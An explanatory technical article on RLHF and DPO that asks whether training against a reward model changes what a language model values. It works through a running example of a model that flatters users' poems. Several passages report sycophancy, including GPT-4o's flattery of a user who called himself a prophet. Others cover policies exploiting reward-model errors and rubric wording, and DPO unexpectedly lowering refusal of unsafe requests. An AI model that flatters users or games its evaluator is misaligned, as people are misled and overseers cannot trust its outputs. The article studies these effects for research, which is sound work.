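# Reward models and direct preference optimisation: does a learned evaluator change what a trained model values?

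## Preference data, reward models and what it means for a model to value something

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. Raters compare pairs of responses, a separate network called a reward model learns to score responses as the raters would, and the language model then learns to produce responses that score highly. OpenAI set the standard recipe in 2022 with InstructGPT, and ChatGPT made the method famous. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which appeared in May 2023, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) treats both as one stage in a longer process that now often includes reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

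Reward modelling and direct preference optimisation can start from the same comparisons, but only reward modelling uses the raters' comparisons to train an evaluator (anything that scores or ranks responses), which is then used to train the model. The question here is whether that difference affects what the trained model values.

The running example is a model that praises users' work because raters liked praise. When someone pastes in a poem, the model calls it wonderful. A real model went much further in April 2025, when an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely flattering. Lambert describes a user who said they felt like both "god" and a "prophet", which the model called "incredibly powerful".

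### From the rater to the training set

Raters compare responses instead of scoring them because people score inconsistently. Archit Sharma's Stanford lecture slides, *The Post-Training Frontier*, illustrate this with summaries of a news story about a small earthquake. A summary that wrongly reports massive damage might get 4.1, 6.6 or 3.2 out of ten, depending on who scores it. Ranking it below an accurate summary and above one about the Bay Area's weather is easier and can be more reliable.

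A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chip maker NVIDIA produced about 40,000 comparisons with more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries. The prompts came from people's conversations with chatbots, and two different models from a pool of 17 answered each one. Three to five annotators independently compared the two answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero, and each wrote a sentence or two explaining their score.

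Suppose the prompt is the poem, the first response lists its faults and the second praises it. Four annotators give 2, 2, 1 and −2. Wang and colleagues keep the three scores that agree best, so they drop the −2. They average the rest and round to get 2, which makes the praise the preferred response. If the three remaining scores had differed by more than 2, they would have dropped the whole item. Items that average out at zero stay in the published data but not in the reward model's training set. The simplest form of training uses only the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one, leaving out the annotators' written reasons and the −2 from the one who thought the praise was empty.

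Filtering of this kind removes noise, but it can't remove a bias that most raters share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions may make correlated errors, which a check for agreement would miss. Lambert also notes that both responses in a pair may be wrong, since the chosen one only has to beat the other.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that raters were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views. ("Sycophancy" here means telling users what they want to hear.) More recent measurements suggest the effect is modest. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an automated grader to score how far each response validated the user, across three public datasets. In HH-RLHF, which Anthropic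 collected from crowdworkers, raters preferred the more validating response in 35.5% of comparisons and the less validating one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, whose annotators come from five countries.

The category closest to the poem is claims about the user's own actions and outputs. The gaps across the three datasets were 15.1, 11.5 and 3.1 points for valid claims, and 8.6, 7.9 and −1.5 points for claims nobody could verify. So raters lean towards validating unverifiable claims in two of the three datasets, but they favour validation more strongly when the claims are valid.

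### What the model is like before it meets the pairs

Preference training starts from a model that has already been trained. A base model, trained on web text, continues whatever text it receives. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may well produce more questions about capitals. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corrects this by training the model on example responses, raising the probability of each response given its prompt, until the model normally answers.

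SFT also shifts a model's opinions. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same small Llama 3 model on two datasets, neither of which contained preference pairs, and tracked its answers about immigration. Fine-tuning on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised the probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, with nearly all of the rise in the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a synthetic set of tasks, barely changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15.

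Some habits begin in pretraining. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models from successive stages of training. Every base model shifted its answer towards a claim in the prompt, and shifted more when the claim was attributed to a professor than to an unreliable source. Dropping a correct answer because the user objects was largely absent from base models but appeared in every later version, including those whose only further training was SFT. Raters' preferences may therefore explain only part of a model's flattery, and any fair comparison of RLHF with DPO has to start both from the same SFT model.

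### Policy, reference model and KL divergence

The policy is the language model in training, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The reference model is a frozen copy of the starting point, usually the SFT model. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference model's. It equals the sum, over all possible responses, of the policy's probability multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio of that probability to the reference model's.

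Pretend that the poem allows only two responses, praise and criticism. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. After some training, the policy gives praise 0.8 and criticism 0.2. With natural logarithms, the KL divergence is

0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 ≈ 0.19.

If the policy had not moved, the answer would be zero. If it praised 99% of the time, the answer would be about 0.64. The measure is harshest on a policy that often produces what the reference model almost never did: going from 1% praise to 50% costs about 1.6. (Real models have far too many possible responses to add up, so in practice one samples some from the policy and averages the log-ratios.)

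RLHF subtracts a multiple of this number from the score to penalise the model for drifting away from the reference model. It does this because the scores are imperfect, and they are least reliable for text unlike anything the raters saw.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Pairs contain no scores, so something has to turn "praise beat criticism" into numbers. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives each response a score r and sets

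P(A is preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A difference of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. Adding ten to every score changes nothing, because only the differences between scores matter. Training a reward model means adjusting its scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula.

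A win rate can also be converted back into a score difference. Excluding ties, the more validating response won about 59% of the time in the HH-RLHF figures above, which corresponds to a score difference of roughly 0.35. Training can turn even this mild preference among raters into something close to a fixed habit. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse the policy that maximises score minus a KL penalty. They study agreement with false beliefs, but the same arithmetic applies to praise. If the reference model praises half the time and praise scores 0.35 more than criticism, the best policy praises 59% of the time when the KL penalty has a weight of 1, and 97% of the time when the weight is 0.1. This amplification requires a reference model that already produces both kinds of response.

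### What "values" can mean

Lambert warns that the word "value" has two unrelated uses in this literature. In reinforcement learning it means a numerical estimate of future reward, while in discussions of alignment it means a moral or ethical principle. This section is concerned only with the ethical use, which still covers claims of very different strength.

The weakest claim about what a model values concerns its expressed values, the positions it takes on questions that call for a value judgement, such as "Should we stop immigration?" rather than "What is the current immigration rate?" Bhatia and colleagues asked each model 550 value-judgement questions on 11 topics, drew five answers to each, and had GPT-4o classify every answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. They call the average for a topic the model's value on it. For the praising model, one would ask whether teachers should compliment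 weak work. This method is inexpensive and repeatable, and it measures what the model writes about values.

A stronger claim is that the behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations, so that a model that learned to praise poems would also approve a faulty contract, or bad code when reviewing a colleague's work. Asking the model is a poor way to test this. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) borrows economists' distinction between stated preferences, here the principles a model gives in reply to general prompts, and revealed preferences, the pattern of its decisions in concrete cases. *Mind the Gap* (2026), reviewing earlier work, notes that the two often diverge in language models. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) cites studies on both sides, including some that predicted behaviour from stated values in particular settings. It concludes that models' self-descriptions reflect a general theory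 of how AI behaves, with a favourable bias when the question is about the model itself. Choices with consequences are better evidence. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), twenty models from ten providers chose between tasks and then had to do the ones they chose.

The strongest claim is that the model pursues a goal, meaning that it acts to bring about some outcome, including in situations unlike its training. Behaviour that carries over to new situations doesn't establish this by itself, since a model could compliment people everywhere out of habit, without aiming at any outcome. Even if the model has a goal, the praise fits at least three: "be kind", "please the user" and "score well". Telling them apart requires situations in which they would lead to different behaviour.

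| Situation | "Be kind" | "Please the user" | "Score well" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A user shares a decent first poem | Praise | Praise | Praise |
| A user wants to spend their savings on printing a weak novel, and hopes to hear that it is good | Gentle warning | Praise | Praise, if raters rewarded it |
| A user wants help mocking a classmate's poem | Refusal, or something milder | Mockery | Whatever the evaluator marks up |
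| The prompt mentions a grader that deducts points for compliments | Encouragement | Praise | No praise |

These predictions are rough, because a model that aims to please might work out that this user wants the truth. Another problem is that preference data may consist mostly of cases like the decent first poem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise a version of this worry. They suggest that a dataset full of valid claims may reward validation for the right reason and still teach the model to associate reward with agreeing with the user more broadly.

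The text of a model's praise doesn't reliably reveal the motive behind it either. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, instructed a Gemma 2 model to play characters who agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict, and ran each through 948 socially awkward situations. A classifier given only the text identified the motive 57.8% of the time, doing best on the approval-seekers because of their flattery. The model's internal activations separated the three motives perfectly from the fourteenth layer on, and with about 97% accuracy when the situation alone, with no assigned character, supplied the motive. This is encouraging for efforts to identify motives from activations, but the motives came from the prompt, which the activations may partly reflect. The experiment doesn't show that preference training gives a model any of these motives as a lasting goal.

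### The question, and three kinds of "internalised evaluator"

We can train two copies of one SFT model on the same preference pairs, one by RLHF with a reward model and the other by DPO. The question is whether the copies then differ in their expressed values, in how their behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations, or in any goal they pursue.

One simple argument that they shouldn't is that, as Archit Sharma points out, the preference labels are the only outside information in either method, and a reward model can't add opinions that the raters never gave. But a reward model also scores responses that no rater saw, and those scores depend on how that particular network generalises. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced DPO, left open how its policies generalise beyond the training distribution compared with learning from an explicit reward function. RLHF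 also normally trains on fresh responses from the policy, while DPO normally uses a fixed set, so a difference between the two copies in an experiment could come from the training data instead of the reward model.

Discussion of all this often slides between three things that one might call an internalised evaluator.

The DPO paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", refers to the implicit reward, which is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. In the two-response example, with the constant set to 1, praise has an implicit reward of ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 and criticism has one of ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92. The difference is 1.39, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts back into an 80% preference for praise. The same calculation works for any policy and reference model, whether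 or not DPO produced the policy. It only redescribes the model's probabilities, so we can't infer from it what the model is trying to do.

The case is different when a model judges its own answers, because the model itself does the judging. In an example that Archit Sharma takes from Anthropic's work on "constitutional" AI, a model first helps a user break into a neighbour's wifi. Asked to identify what was harmful in its reply, it names the invasion of privacy, and then rewrites the reply as a refusal. A model can have this skill without applying it in its ordinary answers. The praising model might well rate an honest review above its own gushing one if asked to grade both, and still write gushing reviews afterwards.

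The remaining possibility is that the evaluator's approval has become a goal for the model (the "score well" column of the table). Evidence for that has to come from situations where the trained behaviour would lose approval, as with the grader that deducts points for compliments. Neither an implicit reward that favours praise nor skill at grading is evidence of such a goal.

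## Training against a separate reward model

RLHF starts from an SFT model. Trainers first fit a reward model to the preference pairs, then use its scores to train the policy on prompts that have no preference data. For InstructGPT, according to Lambert, OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

### Fitting the reward model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token it computes a long list of numbers called the hidden state, and its output layer turns the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. To make a reward model, trainers usually copy the SFT model and remove this output layer, as described in *OpenRLHF* (2024), a paper on an open-source training framework. They replace it with a scalar head, a small layer that turns the hidden state into a single number. The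 network reads the prompt and response together, and the head usually uses the hidden state at the last token, by which point the network has processed the whole response.

Training then applies the Bradley–Terry formula. For a prompt x with a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)),

and trainers minimise its average over all the pairs. Suppose raters preferred the review that calls the poem wonderful, but the new reward model gives it 0.4 and gives the critical review 0.9. The difference is −0.5, so the model puts the probability of the raters' choice at 38%, and the loss is 0.97. After some training the scores might be 1.4 and 0.2, which gives 77% and a loss of 0.26. The pressure to widen the gap is proportional to one minus the probability, so it has fallen from 0.62 to 0.23. Pairs that the reward model gets wrong therefore have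 the most influence on it.

Since only differences between scores matter, many trainers shift the scores so that they average zero. They usually go through the data only once, because reward models overfit easily. InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and nine responses yield 36 pairs. Those pairs overlap heavily, and the reward model overfitted when OpenAI shuffled them into the dataset as if they were independent. Lambert explains that OpenAI fixed this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch and averaging their losses.

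### Optimising the policy

The policy starts as another copy of the SFT model. The objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(policy ‖ reference),

where E is the average over prompts x and over responses y that the policy itself produces. The coefficient β sets how much extra reward it takes to justify a given move away from the reference model.

In each round, the policy samples responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. The training code also calculates the penalty by comparing each token's probability under the policy and under the reference model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, applies the penalty at every token and the score once, at the end of the response. The algorithm then changes the policy's weights to make responses that did better than expected more probable and the others less probable.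 The next round uses responses from the changed policy.

Choosing a token is a discrete step, so, as *Direct Preference Optimization* points out, trainers can't simply differentiate the objective with respect to the policy's weights. They use reinforcement learning instead, which treats the reward model as a black box and works only from its scores.

Algorithms differ in how they measure "better than expected". Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, trains an additional network to predict, at each point in a response, how much reward is still to come. PPO also limits how much a single update can change the model. A newer and simpler algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average. If four reviews of the poem score 0, 1, 1 and 2, the average is 1. GRPO makes the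 last review more probable and the first less probable, and does not push the other two in either direction.

Real training runs often depart from the two-term objective. OpenAI trained InstructGPT with a third term, which rewarded the policy for still predicting ordinary pretraining text well, because RLHF alone had lowered its results on public language benchmarks. The KL penalty is also optional. Lambert writes that most RLHF implementations still use one as of 2026, but *GLM-5* (2026), a report on the Chinese model of that name, describes removing it from reinforcement learning on reasoning problems to speed up improvement. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often has much the same effect as stopping the run once the policy has moved a set distance.

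### The closed-form optimum

The two-term objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best possible policy is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where π_ref is the reference model and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. In words, the new probability is proportional to the old one times exp(reward/β).

Suppose the reference model has three possible responses to the poem.

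| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Product, β = 1 | New probability, β = 1 | Product, β = 0.5 | New probability, β = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lists the faults | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Mixes praise and criticism | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 2.22 | 0.16 |
| Calls it wonderful | 0.2 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 | 10.92 | 0.80 |
| Sum | 1 | | 2.79 | 1 | 13.64 | 1 |

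The mixed review becomes slightly less likely at β = 1 even though its reward is above zero, because only its reward relative to the alternatives matters. Halving β cuts its probability to 0.16 and raises the gushing review's from one in five under the reference model to four in five.

At β = 1, the new policy has an average reward of 1.35 and a KL penalty of 0.32, for a total of 1.03. The unchanged reference model would score 0.70, with no penalty. A policy that always called the poem wonderful would receive the full reward of 2, but a penalty of 1.61 would reduce its total to 0.39.

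No other policy does better, because at the optimum, each response's reward minus β × log(new probability / reference probability) must be the same. If this value were higher for one response, moving some probability to that response would improve the total. In the β = 1 example, it is 1.03 for all three responses. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the formula this way, by setting the derivative of the objective to zero. The formula can also be rearranged to give rewards in terms of probabilities, and DPO depends on that.

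A response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward, and one that starts with some probability always keeps some. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from this that the KL penalty prevents collapse onto a few responses. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that the penalty only opposes it and needs careful tuning. The example favours this more cautious view, because at β = 0.1 the gushing review has a probability of about 99.99%. The other two remain possible, but almost no user would ever see them.

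The exponential also makes the optimum very sensitive to scoring errors. A fourth response might be an odd string that the reference model produces once in a million tries and that the reward model mistakenly scores at 10. The optimal policy would produce it 0.8% of the time at β = 1 and about 97% of the time at β = 0.5. An actual training run might never reach that optimum, because the policy has to sample the string before the reward model can score it. A run that stops early or samples too little will end with a different policy.

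### RLHF as Bayesian updating

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by how well that possibility fits the evidence, then rescales. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the reference model as the prior, exp(reward/β) as the evidence, and the optimal policy as the posterior. Before training, the odds of the gushing review against the list of faults are 0.2 to 0.5, or 0.4. With β = 1, a reward difference of 2 multiplies the odds by exp(2), about 7.4, which makes them roughly 3 to 1. With β = 0.5, the multiplier is about 55 and the odds become 22 to 1. A larger β, meaning a heavier KL penalty, therefore weakens the evidence and makes the update smaller.

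On this view, training approximates the posterior. Korbak and colleagues show that maximising the RLHF objective is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from the policy to the optimal policy. In the example, the unchanged reference model falls 0.33 short of the best achievable total, and its KL divergence from the optimal policy is also 0.33.

They use this to argue that the KL penalty is more than a safety precaution. Without it, the best policy gives the single highest-scoring response every time, even if the reward model is perfect and the algorithm has explored every possible response. Most people wouldn't want that from a language model, however good the response. They also point out that reinforcement learning without the penalty degrades models, while a related method that minimises a KL divergence without reinforcement learning works about as well as RLHF. From this they infer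 that RLHF succeeds more because it stays close to a sensible target distribution than because it maximises reward.

The mathematics is sound, and researchers still use it. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), for example, repeats the proof in work on simulating reinforcement learning for "black-box" agents. But calling a score "evidence" overstates its value, because a reward of 2 reflects the poem's quality only through the raters' judgement and the reward model's imitation of it. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that InstructGPT's annotators agreed only 72% of the time. They also say that the Bayesian view does not yet explain why average reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence in experiments at Anthropic, and that it gives little help in choosing settings such as β.

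On the Bayesian reading, RLHF seems to have a rather mild effect on what a model values. It changes how often the policy does things that the reference model could already do, and the formula doesn't require the policy to represent the evaluator or care about its scores. This is only a weak reason not to assume that training on rewards produces a reward-seeking model, because the formula fixes the probability of each response but not how the network computes it. A policy could give the gushing review its 53% out of habit, or by working out what raters tend to like. The network may also be unable to represent the exact posterior, as Korbak and colleagues note. And since training covers a limited set of prompts, the policy's behaviour on all the others depends on how the network generalises.

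### What passes from the evaluator to the policy

For each response, the policy's training uses only one number from the reward model, not the reward model's weights, its hidden states or any account of why the response got that score. If one reward model responds to warmth and another to length, but they give the same scores to every response the policy samples, they will train the same policy.

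This holds even when the evaluator gives written reasons. In *Writer-R1* (2026), which trains models for creative writing, an evaluator scores each response on several criteria and comments on its strengths and possible improvements. The code divides the total score by the maximum to get the reward. The comments go to a separate procedure for revising drafts. If the scoring call fails, the code substitutes a reward of 0.4, which the update treats the same as a real score of 0.4.

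Each score carries little information, but scores for several responses to each of 31,000 prompts could together reveal a lot about what the reward model favours, at least among the kinds of response that the policy produces. A policy can therefore closely match the reward model's preferences without access to how the reward model works. The scores still don't determine what the policy learns from them, since high scores for gushing reviews are equally consistent with "be kind", "please the user" and "score well".

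Once training is over, the developer normally deploys the policy without the reward model, so anything the reward model contributed has to be in the policy's changed weights. The exception is best-of-N sampling, in which the language model drafts several answers to a user's question and a reward model picks the one to show. Korbak and colleagues treat methods that filter or steer a model's output in this way as another route to the same kind of posterior. RLHF and best-of-N sampling can produce similar text, but only RLHF changes the language model's weights, so switching off the reward model in best-of-N sampling ends its influence immediately.

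### Scores, critiques and rubrics

A scalar head gives the trainer the least to inspect because it outputs a score without an explanation. The trainer can still test it by varying a response, for example by adding compliments to a review, and seeing how the score changes. The GLM-5 report describes learned scoring models of this type as efficient and consistent, but easier for the policy to exploit than evaluators that write out their judgement. GLM-5's developers combine both with rule-based checks, which are precise but work only for criteria that can be stated as fixed rules.

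A generative reward model is a language model that writes a critique before giving its verdict. Lambert reproduces a well-known prompt for such a judge, with instructions to give a short explanation first and to ignore the answers' length and order. The trainer can read the critique and see, for example, that the judge praised a review for its "supportive tone".

However, the critique may not be what produced the verdict. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, trained judges to list criteria, compare two responses on each one and then name an overall winner. When they rewarded a judge only for naming the right winner, its accuracy on the winner rose from 72.8% to 74.9%, but its accuracy on the individual criteria fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Part of their remedy was to reward the judge for agreeing with a second, frozen model that assessed one criterion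 at a time without access to the overall verdict. Together with guidance from high-quality reference criteria, this raised accuracy to 76.7% on winners and 65.8% on criteria. About a third of the judgements on individual criteria were still wrong.

It is unsettled whether written critiques make for better judges overall. Lambert says that generative reward models tend to score lower than conventional ones on benchmarks. In a more recent comparison by Chen and colleagues, their best judge scored lower than a larger scalar model on RewardBench (87.2% to 93.8%) but higher on RM-Bench (75.7% to 67.3%), a test that penalises reward models for being swayed by style.

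A rubric sets out the criteria in advance, often separately for each prompt. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes how a judge, usually a language model, scores the response on each criterion, and the reward is the weighted sum of these scores. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, the judge is a small model that answers yes or no to each criterion and stays fixed while the policy trains. A rubric for the poem might give 5 points for identifying a weakness the writer could fix, 3 for naming a specific strength and 2 for a kind tone. A gushing review that mentions one good image would get 5 out of 10, while a kind, honest review that also identifies a fixable weakness could get all 10.

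With a rubric, the trainer can check before training starts whether the criteria and weights are right, and can see afterwards which criteria a response met. *RubricBench* (2026) presents rubrics as the field's answer to both opaque scores and critiques that rationalise a biased verdict. But a rubric may leave out something important, and a policy can learn to satisfy only its wording. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training against a rubric raised a model's coverage score by 5.5 points while its score on physicians' criteria fell by 28.1.

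Some developers have stopped using scalar heads. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that, for tasks without checkable answers, it replaced them with rubric-guided data and a generative reward model. The policy itself acts as the judge, and reinforcement learning trains the same network both to respond and to judge, so the evaluator is no longer separate. DeepSeek uses this method to train specialist models for particular domains, then trains the final model to match the output probabilities of more than ten specialists.

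## Training directly on preference pairs

In DPO, as in DeepSeek's set-up, the policy is also the evaluator, but it never writes a judgement. Its score for a response depends on how much more probable that response has become since training began. Training adjusts the probabilities so that the responses raters preferred score higher than the ones they rejected.

### From the optimum to a loss

The derivation in *Direct Preference Optimization* starts from the closed-form optimum of the RLHF objective,

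π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

RLHF starts with a reward and looks for the policy. DPO works in the other direction. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log π*(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + r(x, y)/β − log Z(x),

and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. The second is impractical to calculate, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response to the prompt. Fortunately, the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. For a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r, that difference is

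r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) = β log(π*(y_c|x)/π_ref(y_c|x)) − β log(π*(y_r|x)/π_ref(y_r|x)).

Both responses answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) cancels. Applying σ to the difference gives the probability that raters prefer y_c. Nobody knows π* in advance, so DPO puts the policy in training, π, in its place and makes the raters' actual choices as probable as possible:

loss = −log σ(β log(π(y_c|x)/π_ref(y_c|x)) − β log(π(y_r|x)/π_ref(y_r|x))),

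averaged over all the pairs. This is the reward model's loss with implicit rewards in place of the scalar head's scores. Lambert says people often misunderstand this point: DPO does learn a reward model, and the language model is that reward model's optimal policy.

We can check this with the three reviews of the poem. Here is the optimal policy at β = 1 again, with the implicit rewards calculated from its probabilities.

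| Response | Reference probability | Optimal policy | Implicit reward | Original reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lists the faults | 0.5 | 0.179 | −1.027 | 0 |
| Mixes praise and criticism | 0.3 | 0.292 | −0.027 | 1 |
| Calls it wonderful | 0.2 | 0.529 | 0.973 | 2 |

Each implicit reward is lower than the original reward by log Z, which is 1.027, so the rewards of neighbouring responses still differ by 1. At β = 0.5, neighbouring log-ratios differ by 2, and multiplying by β brings the difference back to 1. So DPO and RLHF produce the same policy under ideal conditions, though real training often does not meet those conditions.

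The loss needs only four numbers per pair: the log-probability of each response under the policy and under the reference model. The reference model's two numbers never change, so trainers can calculate them in advance, which Lambert says halves peak memory use. Training involves no sampling or reinforcement learning. Lambert dates DPO's spread from October 2023, when the model Zephyr-β used it, after people had worked out that it needs surprisingly low learning rates. Llama 3 Instruct and NVIDIA's Nemotron 4 340B later used DPO or a variant.

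The DPO paper describes sampling both responses in each pair from the SFT model and having people compare them. In practice, trainers often reuse public datasets, whose responses may come from other models. When the SFT model behind a dataset isn't available, the paper recommends first fine-tuning a model on the chosen responses and using that as the reference model.

### What each update does

Each training step moves the policy's weights in the direction

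β × σ(r̂(x, y_r) − r̂(x, y_c)) × [∇ log π(y_c|x) − ∇ log π(y_r|x)],

where r̂ is the implicit reward and ∇ log π(y|x) is the change in the weights that raises a response's log-probability fastest. The bracket pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down. The sigmoid controls how hard, depending on how wrongly the implicit reward currently ranks the pair. Reward model training weights its pairs in the same way. The weighting matters in practice, because a version without it could make the language model degenerate in the DPO paper's experiments.

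Suppose 100 raters compare the gushing review with the mixed one, and 73 prefer the gushing one, as Bradley–Terry predicts for a reward difference of 1. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and every comparison has a weight of 0.5. The majority votes therefore outweigh the minority votes, and training widens the gap between the implicit rewards in favour of the gushing review. When the gap reaches 1, the 73 majority votes have a weight of 0.27 each and the 27 minority votes have a weight of 0.73 each. The two sides now balance and the gap stops growing, whereas without the minority votes it would grow without limit.

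The implicit reward can rank a pair correctly even when the policy produces the rejected response more often. Suppose training has moved the probability of the list of faults from 0.5 to 0.4 and that of the gushing review from 0.2 to 0.3. The implicit reward now puts the gushing review ahead by 0.63, and the weight has dropped to 0.35, but the policy still produces the list of faults more often. Similarly, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, found that in real models trained with DPO, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs.

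### An evaluator that moves with the policy

RLHF's reward model normally stays fixed while the policy trains. In DPO, the evaluator and the policy share the same weights, so every update changes both. DPO is usually run offline, meaning the policy generates no responses during training. The loss is computed only on the two responses in each stored pair, so the responses the policy would currently write are not scored.

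A trainer could calculate the implicit reward of a new response, but it would be a poor check on drift, because any response that has become more probable since training began has a positive implicit reward by definition. If DPO taught the policy to answer requests for poems with recipes, those recipes would have a high implicit reward. An explicit reward model might also score the recipes wrongly, but its score wouldn't rise just because the policy had started producing them.

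### When the chosen response loses probability

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between two implicit rewards, so both responses can become less probable as long as the rejected one falls further. Suppose the gushing review is paired only with the list of faults in the data. Both policies below have an implicit reward gap of 2 on that pair, so they have the same loss.

| Response | Reference model | Policy A | Policy B |
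| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lists the faults (rejected) | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Mixes praise and criticism (in no pair) | 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.87 |
| Calls it wonderful (chosen) | 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.10 |

Policy A is the RLHF optimum described earlier. Policy B halves the probability of the response that raters chose and moves most of the probability to the mixed review. The mixed review also has the highest implicit reward of the three responses under policy B, at 1.06, even though raters never compared it with another response. The outcome in this case is arguably an improvement, but only by luck.

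Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They trained three small models with DPO on one prompt at a time, with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell on average from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, and "Yes" was among the answers that became more likely. Some of the other shifts were harmless. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to variants such as a lower-case "yes".

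Their explanation is that similar responses share most of their internal representation. A simple example is a model that places answers on a single scale, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2, and can only shift its preference towards one end or the other. To favour "No" over "Never", it has to shift towards the positive end, which favours "Yes" most of all. Real models have thousands of dimensions, but the update still follows the difference between the two responses, and moving in that direction can favour a third response.

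Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. They sampled two responses to each request from each model and marked refusals as preferable to compliance. The models already refused most of the requests, so for over 70% of them both responses were refusals, and the one that a separate reward model scored higher was marked as preferred. After DPO, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Rates on held-out requests fell by similar amounts.

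This result makes it harder to infer a model's values from its training labels, because the models became more compliant even though no label favoured complying over refusing. Stale data can't be the cause, since each model had written its own pairs. The experiment was narrow, though, with small models and a dataset full of near-duplicates. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has worked well for general instruction-following, which suggests that displacement is often benign there.

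Training on only the 5% of pairs whose two responses had the least similar internal representations prevented the fall in refusals. Adding an SFT term, which directly rewards the policy for making the chosen response probable, also prevented the fall but raised refusal rates less than filtering the pairs did.

### When every label points the same way

In the example with 100 raters, the 27 dissenters kept the gap from growing past 1. Most preference datasets record no such dissent, because each pair appears once with one label, even if several annotators judged it, as they did for NVIDIA's dataset.

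If every label for a pair prefers the same response, a wider gap always lowers the loss. The loss is 0.31 at a gap of 1, 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10. The best gap is therefore infinite, which means the rejected response has zero probability. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that this is true for every value of β. β is supposed to control how close the policy stays to the reference model, but it therefore has less effect as the labels become more one-sided. They confirmed this with a toy policy that chose among three actions, a, b and c. The data contained one comparison for each pair: a was preferred to b, a to c, and b to c. After DPO training, the policy always chose a, whatever the value of β.

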